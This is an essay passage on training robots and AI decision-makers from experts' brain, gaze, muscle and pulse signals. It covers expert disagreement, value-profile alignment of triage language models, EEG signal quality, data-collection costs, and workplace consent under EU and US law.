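Researchers often average signals from several people to reduce noise, but averaging can hide disagreement. Suppose six of ten surgeons react with strong alarm to a manoeuvre and four don't react at all. The average is the same as if all ten had been moderately alarmed, so a policy trained on it would receive a moderate penalty.

Disagreement may be common even among people doing the same simple task. In Lopez-Cardona and colleagues' reading experiment, the three readers assigned to each question all agreed on only 214 of 652 responses. Readers could skip questions, so some of the remaining cases reflect missing answers rather than disagreement. When several people read the same response, the researchers averaged their gaze measurements.

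The surgeons' reactions also don't show why they disagree. The six who were alarmed may rate the risk of bleeding from the manoeuvre higher than the other four do, and data on earlier operations could settle how large that risk is. Or all ten may agree about the risk but differ over whether a faster operation is worth it. More recordings can't resolve that disagreement, so someone has to decide whose values the machine should follow.

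### Asking experts directly

Asking experts makes it easier to separate their beliefs about risk from their values. A researcher can tell two surgeons to assume the same 5% risk and then ask whether each would operate. If they choose differently, their estimates of that risk can't be the reason.

DARPA, the US defence research agency, applied a similar idea to emergency medicine in its In the Moment programme. The programme describes trusted decision-makers by their attributes and measures how closely an algorithm's choices match those attributes. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) presents a dataset for testing language models in this way. Its attributes come from earlier literature and interviews with experts in triage, the process of deciding which patients to treat first.

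The dataset covers six attributes: following protocol, fairness, risk aversion, continuing care, utilitarianism and moral desert (what people deserve). Each scenario offers choices that reflect a high or low level of an attribute. A developer can ask a model to match a chosen profile and check whether its decisions change accordingly.

*ALIGN* (2025) gives an example with two injured people, a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief. The thief's injuries are worse, so the ordinary model treats the thief first. When the researchers ask for a high level of moral desert, the model treats the other person first and cites that person's greater "moral merit".

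Many doctors would reject that decision, and they could because the profile states the value behind it. If a model had learned the same preference from surgeons' brain activity, a hospital might not discover it until the model made a similar choice. A written profile also lets a hospital choose which of its experts' values a machine should not copy.

Asking experts about their values has weaknesses too. Surgeons leave out many of their decisions when they describe an operation, and a choice made calmly on paper may differ from one made under pressure. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of survey questions changed people's answers about their own values.

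Internal signals are harder for an expert to tailor to an audience. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) notes that error-related potentials are automatic and involuntary. Because such signals are involuntary, they may also include reactions the expert would reject on reflection. For example, a surgeon might flinch at sudden bleeding but still consider the cut correct.

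Researchers could use the signals to choose which moments to ask an expert about. After an operation, they could replay the moments when the surgeon's pulse rose or their brain activity showed an error response, and ask the surgeon what alternatives they had considered and why they had rejected them. The answers could distinguish a justified cut from an unjustified one, which pulse alone could not. To test whether the sensors were worth using, researchers could also replay moments chosen at random or by another surgeon, and compare how many important decisions each method uncovered.

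## Recording experts at work: cost, signal quality and consent

A surgeon has to wear sensors during an operation for anyone to replay their reactions afterward. In most of the brain and pulse experiments, people sat in a laboratory in front of a screen or a simulator. In 2026, two companies began recording brain activity during physical work, starting with an easy task.

### A block tower in a warehouse

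The Hungarian news report *Agyhullámok segítségével tanítanák és tennék ügyesebbé a robotokat* (PCWPlus, July 2026) describes a joint trial by Encord, which sells training data to robotics companies, and Zander Labs, a German maker of EEG equipment. In a Californian warehouse, people play Jenga while wearing a headband with a camera that films what they see and sensors that record their EEG. Zander Labs' software then looks for patterns that suggest surprise, uncertainty or intention, so that the training data can include the moments when a person noticed a mistake.

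PCWPlus describes the experiment as an early test run whose effect on robot models had not yet been measured.

A collapsing tower is a poor test of what EEG adds, because the camera films the collapse. A more useful moment is a second or two earlier, when a player feels a block stick and decides to try another. A robot could learn when to stop pulling from an EEG tag on that moment. But the video also shows the player letting go of the block, so the tag would have to come before the hand movement or show more clearly why the player let go.

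The companies' ambitions go well beyond Jenga. Zander Labs' *Aligned Machines* proposes using brain signals to reward and correct robots, and passengers' reactions to check self-driving cars. BrainCo, a rival, has a platform that combines operators' EEG with human demonstrations and robot data. According to eWeek's *BrainCo Unveils EEG Platform That Lets Users Control Robots With Brain Signals*, BrainCo believes this could give robots information about why people act as they do. Evidence from error responses and brain scans gives these sales claims only limited support.

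### Muscle signals

In October 2026, Encord (2026) released EMG-1, which it calls the largest open dataset linking muscle signals to robotic AI development. Meta had already released emg2pose, which contains 370 hours of wrist muscle signals and hand positions from 193 people.

Muscle signals could supply information that ordinary recordings lack. O'Shei (2026) points out in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* that video of a hand does not include the forces at the joints or the sense of touch. A hand holding an egg can look much the same as a hand crushing a sponge, but the forearm muscles behave differently. Muscle signals could therefore help a robot learn how hard to grip, but they describe the action itself and may reveal no more about the expert's judgement than a force sensor in the glove would.

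Researchers also can't tell from a dataset's size whether it improves a robot's performance. They would have to compare policies trained with and without the muscle signals.

### How much of the recording survives

Scalp EEG signals are very faint. Zhuang and colleagues set the threshold between strong and weak responses to a braking car at 1.7 microvolts, while clenching the jaw can produce tens of microvolts or more at nearby electrodes. Turning the head adds further noise by tensing the neck and pulling on the cables.

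Movements that coincide with the surprise are the most misleading. When a tower wobbles, the player may jerk back, and a decoder trained to recognise surprise could learn to recognise the jerk instead. It would look accurate, but a cheap motion sensor could do the same job. Researchers could check for this by training a second decoder on head movements alone and seeing whether EEG improves on it.

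One way to collect many hours of clean recordings is to keep participants seated. Tom's Hardware reports that the start-up Conduit collected about 10,000 hours of neural data for research on turning thoughts into text. Participants sat in small booths and chatted with a language model in two-hour sessions. Conduit found no commercial headset that met its needs, so it built its own, combining EEG with fNIRS. The headsets it uses to collect training data are dense and heavy, which may be tolerable in a booth but would be a serious problem for a surgeon bending over a patient.

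Zander Labs says its hardware takes little time to set up and lets people move freely. It also reports recovering known brain responses from a few printed electrodes on hairless skin. This is plausible, since Vukelić and colleagues didn't need many electrodes either, but their participants were watching a simulated arm rather than using their own arms.

If a four-hour session includes an hour of fitting and calibration, 100 paid hours yield 75 hours of recording. Studies also lose participants. Zhuang and colleagues lost 12 of 32, and at that rate about 47 hours would remain, though the loss might be smaller in a warehouse without virtual-reality headsets.

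Decoders then have to work on the people who remain. Kim and colleagues' decoders for error responses usually worked on new people, while Santaniello and colleagues' fNIRS decoder did not. The problem is still open, and researchers hold competitions on it. *Tracks & Data* (Aristimunha, 2026) describes one in decoding brain and muscle signals, organised around four kinds of change between training and testing, such as pictures absent from the training data.

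If a decoder doesn't transfer from one worker to another, each worker has to supply labelled mistakes. If the decoder needs 100, as in Vukelić and colleagues' experiment, and a Jenga tower falls once every ten minutes, collecting them takes almost 17 hours. Surgeons can't make mistakes on patients to calibrate a headset, so their examples would have to come from a simulator, and the decoder would then have to transfer from the simulator to the operating room.

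### What ordinary demonstrations cost

Developers can already get ordinary recordings in large quantities. NVIDIA's Human-1M, which O'Shei describes, makes public 100,000 hours of first-person video of people working with their hands, along with head and hand tracking and written descriptions. NVIDIA keeps another 900,000 hours private. Smaller teams can collect such data cheaply. *Open-AoE* (2026) presents about 2,000 hours of video that more than 500 people filmed on smartphones. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) lists another collection, EgoVerse, with 1,362 hours from 2,087 people.

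Demonstrations on a real robot cost more. In a launch post on Y Combinator's website, the start-up Sensei estimates that a remote-controlled robot often costs over $40,000, and that robotics companies employ 5 to 20 people to record hundreds of demonstrations a day. Sensei was promoting an alternative, so it had a reason to stress the expense. Handheld grippers avoid the need for a robot. Encord's *Real-world training data collection for Physical AI* offers data from these grippers, first-person video and remote control.

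To compare what the same money would buy, suppose a company already owns its robots and has $50,000 to spend. The other assumptions, which are round figures rather than quoted prices, are as follows:

- Operators earn $50 an hour and work four-hour sessions.
- Each demonstration takes 30 seconds, plus 30 seconds to reset the scene.
- An eye tracker costs $7,000 and takes ten minutes per session to fit and calibrate.
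- An EEG system costs $30,000, takes an hour per session to fit and calibrate, and needs a technician who also earns $50 an hour.
- Each doubling of the number of demonstrations cuts the robot's failures by 10%.

| What the company records | Sessions | Demonstrations | Cut in failures the signal must achieve to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 250 | 60,000 | – |
| Actions and gaze | 215 | 49,450 | 3% |
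| Actions and EEG | 50 | 9,000 | 25% |
| Actions and EEG, with equipment already paid for | 125 | 22,500 | 14% |

Gaze easily passes this test if the roughly 20% cut in failures from GazeAct holds at this scale. But the GazeAct policies learned from far fewer demonstrations, and the benefit could shrink as the data grow. With a method like GABRIL, the company could also save money by tracking the eyes in only some sessions.

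There seems to be no comparable figure for EEG recorded during robot demonstrations, so it is unknown whether EEG would reach 25%. The threshold also depends on how useful extra demonstrations are. If each doubling of demonstrations cut failures by 20%, gaze would have to cut them by 6% and EEG by 46%. If a headset could match an eye tracker's price and set-up time and needed no technician, EEG's threshold would be as low as gaze's. The economics of EEG therefore depend heavily on Zander Labs' claims about its hardware, and an independent test of those claims would be valuable.

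Brain scanning is far more expensive. At an assumed $700 an hour for the scanner, staff and participant, $50,000 buys about 71 hours. Mineault and colleagues suggest a minimum of tens of hours per person, so this would be enough for two or three people. Participants also cannot operate a robot arm while being scanned.

The comparison changes when a company can't simply pay for more demonstrations, as it can with towel folding. Gallbladder removals with a rare complication, for example, take place whether or not anyone records them, so the added cost of recording a signal is the equipment, the set-up and the extra work afterwards. For eye-tracking glasses, that work includes about 15 minutes of labelling to correct errors that can be wider than an artery. Spending an hour fitting an EEG cap would take up the surgeon's expensive time and delay everyone else in the operating room. Gaze again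 looks like the more practical signal to try first.

### Consent at work

The EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in the workplace since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's preamble lists surprise among its examples of emotions and intentions. It excludes the detection of physical states such as fatigue, including by systems that detect tiredness in professional pilots and drivers to prevent accidents.

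An airline could therefore monitor its pilots for fatigue without breaking this ban. It is much more doubtful that the airline could use a decoder to tag the same pilots' surprise and train an autopilot on the results. The airline might argue that a better autopilot improves safety, but the European Commission interprets the safety exception narrowly in its guidelines. The ban concerns inferring emotions, so the airline may be allowed to store raw EEG even if it is not allowed to run the decoder. It is also unclear whether noticing an error counts as an emotion.

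It is also unclear whether the ban covers inferring intentions, because the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system includes them but the ban mentions only emotions. This could matter to EnduRAI, an EU-funded project developing muscle sensors for factory workers and shipyard welders, because it aims to predict workers' intentions as well as detect fatigue. The project says it will comply fully with the AI Act and EU data protection law.

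The Act exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research, which could cover a university hospital's study of its surgeons. A company selling the resulting data to robot makers would have a harder time claiming the exemption. In either case, data protection law requires consent to be freely given, which European regulators consider unlikely when an employer asks for it. A surgeon whose head of department is running the study may not feel able to refuse.

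American law is patchier. California has classed neural data as sensitive personal information since January 2025. Its privacy law entitles employees of larger companies to notice and lets them limit some uses of the data, but doesn't generally require their consent in advance. Colorado requires consent for sensitive data, but its privacy law excludes people acting as employees. Both states define neural data as coming from measurements of the nervous system, so gaze recordings probably fall outside the definition even when they reveal just as much about a driver.

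Several cases in 2026 showed why people might hesitate to wear a headset. An investigation by the journal *Science*, summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Wearable sleep trackers are using your brainwaves to train AI models*, found that consumer companies had collected tens of millions of hours of EEG. Several were using it to develop AI models of brain activity and had not at first said so clearly in their privacy policies. One was Interaxon, which makes the Muse headband for sleep and meditation.

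Recordings of experts may be especially attractive to collect. Hunterbrook alleges that BrainCo harvested brain data from elite athletes, including Formula 1 champions, and from schoolchildren, while receiving money from the Chinese government and a sanctioned military contractor. If the allegation is right, some of the drivers an AI racing controller could most usefully learn from have already given up their data for another purpose, since BrainCo offered them its headbands to improve their focus.

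Military personnel have even less freedom to refuse. *AI-powered military neurotech* (Sternstein, 2026) describes a $1.2 million project in which the US Air Force and the start-up Neurable are studying whether headphones with electrodes can track service members' cognitive fitness. Some scientists worry that technology for monitoring mental states will develop faster than ways to protect the data from misuse. The EU's ban would not cover such a project, because the AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

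Recordings could also damage a surgeon's or pilot's career. A recording that shows an error response two seconds before an injury suggests that the surgeon noticed the problem and carried on, and a patient's lawyer might ask to see it. A hospital could reduce this risk by extracting the training labels and deleting the EEG soon after the operation. Nobody could then check the labels or decode the recording again with a better method, so if the decoder had misclassified a turn of the head as alarm, the error would stay in the training data permanently.
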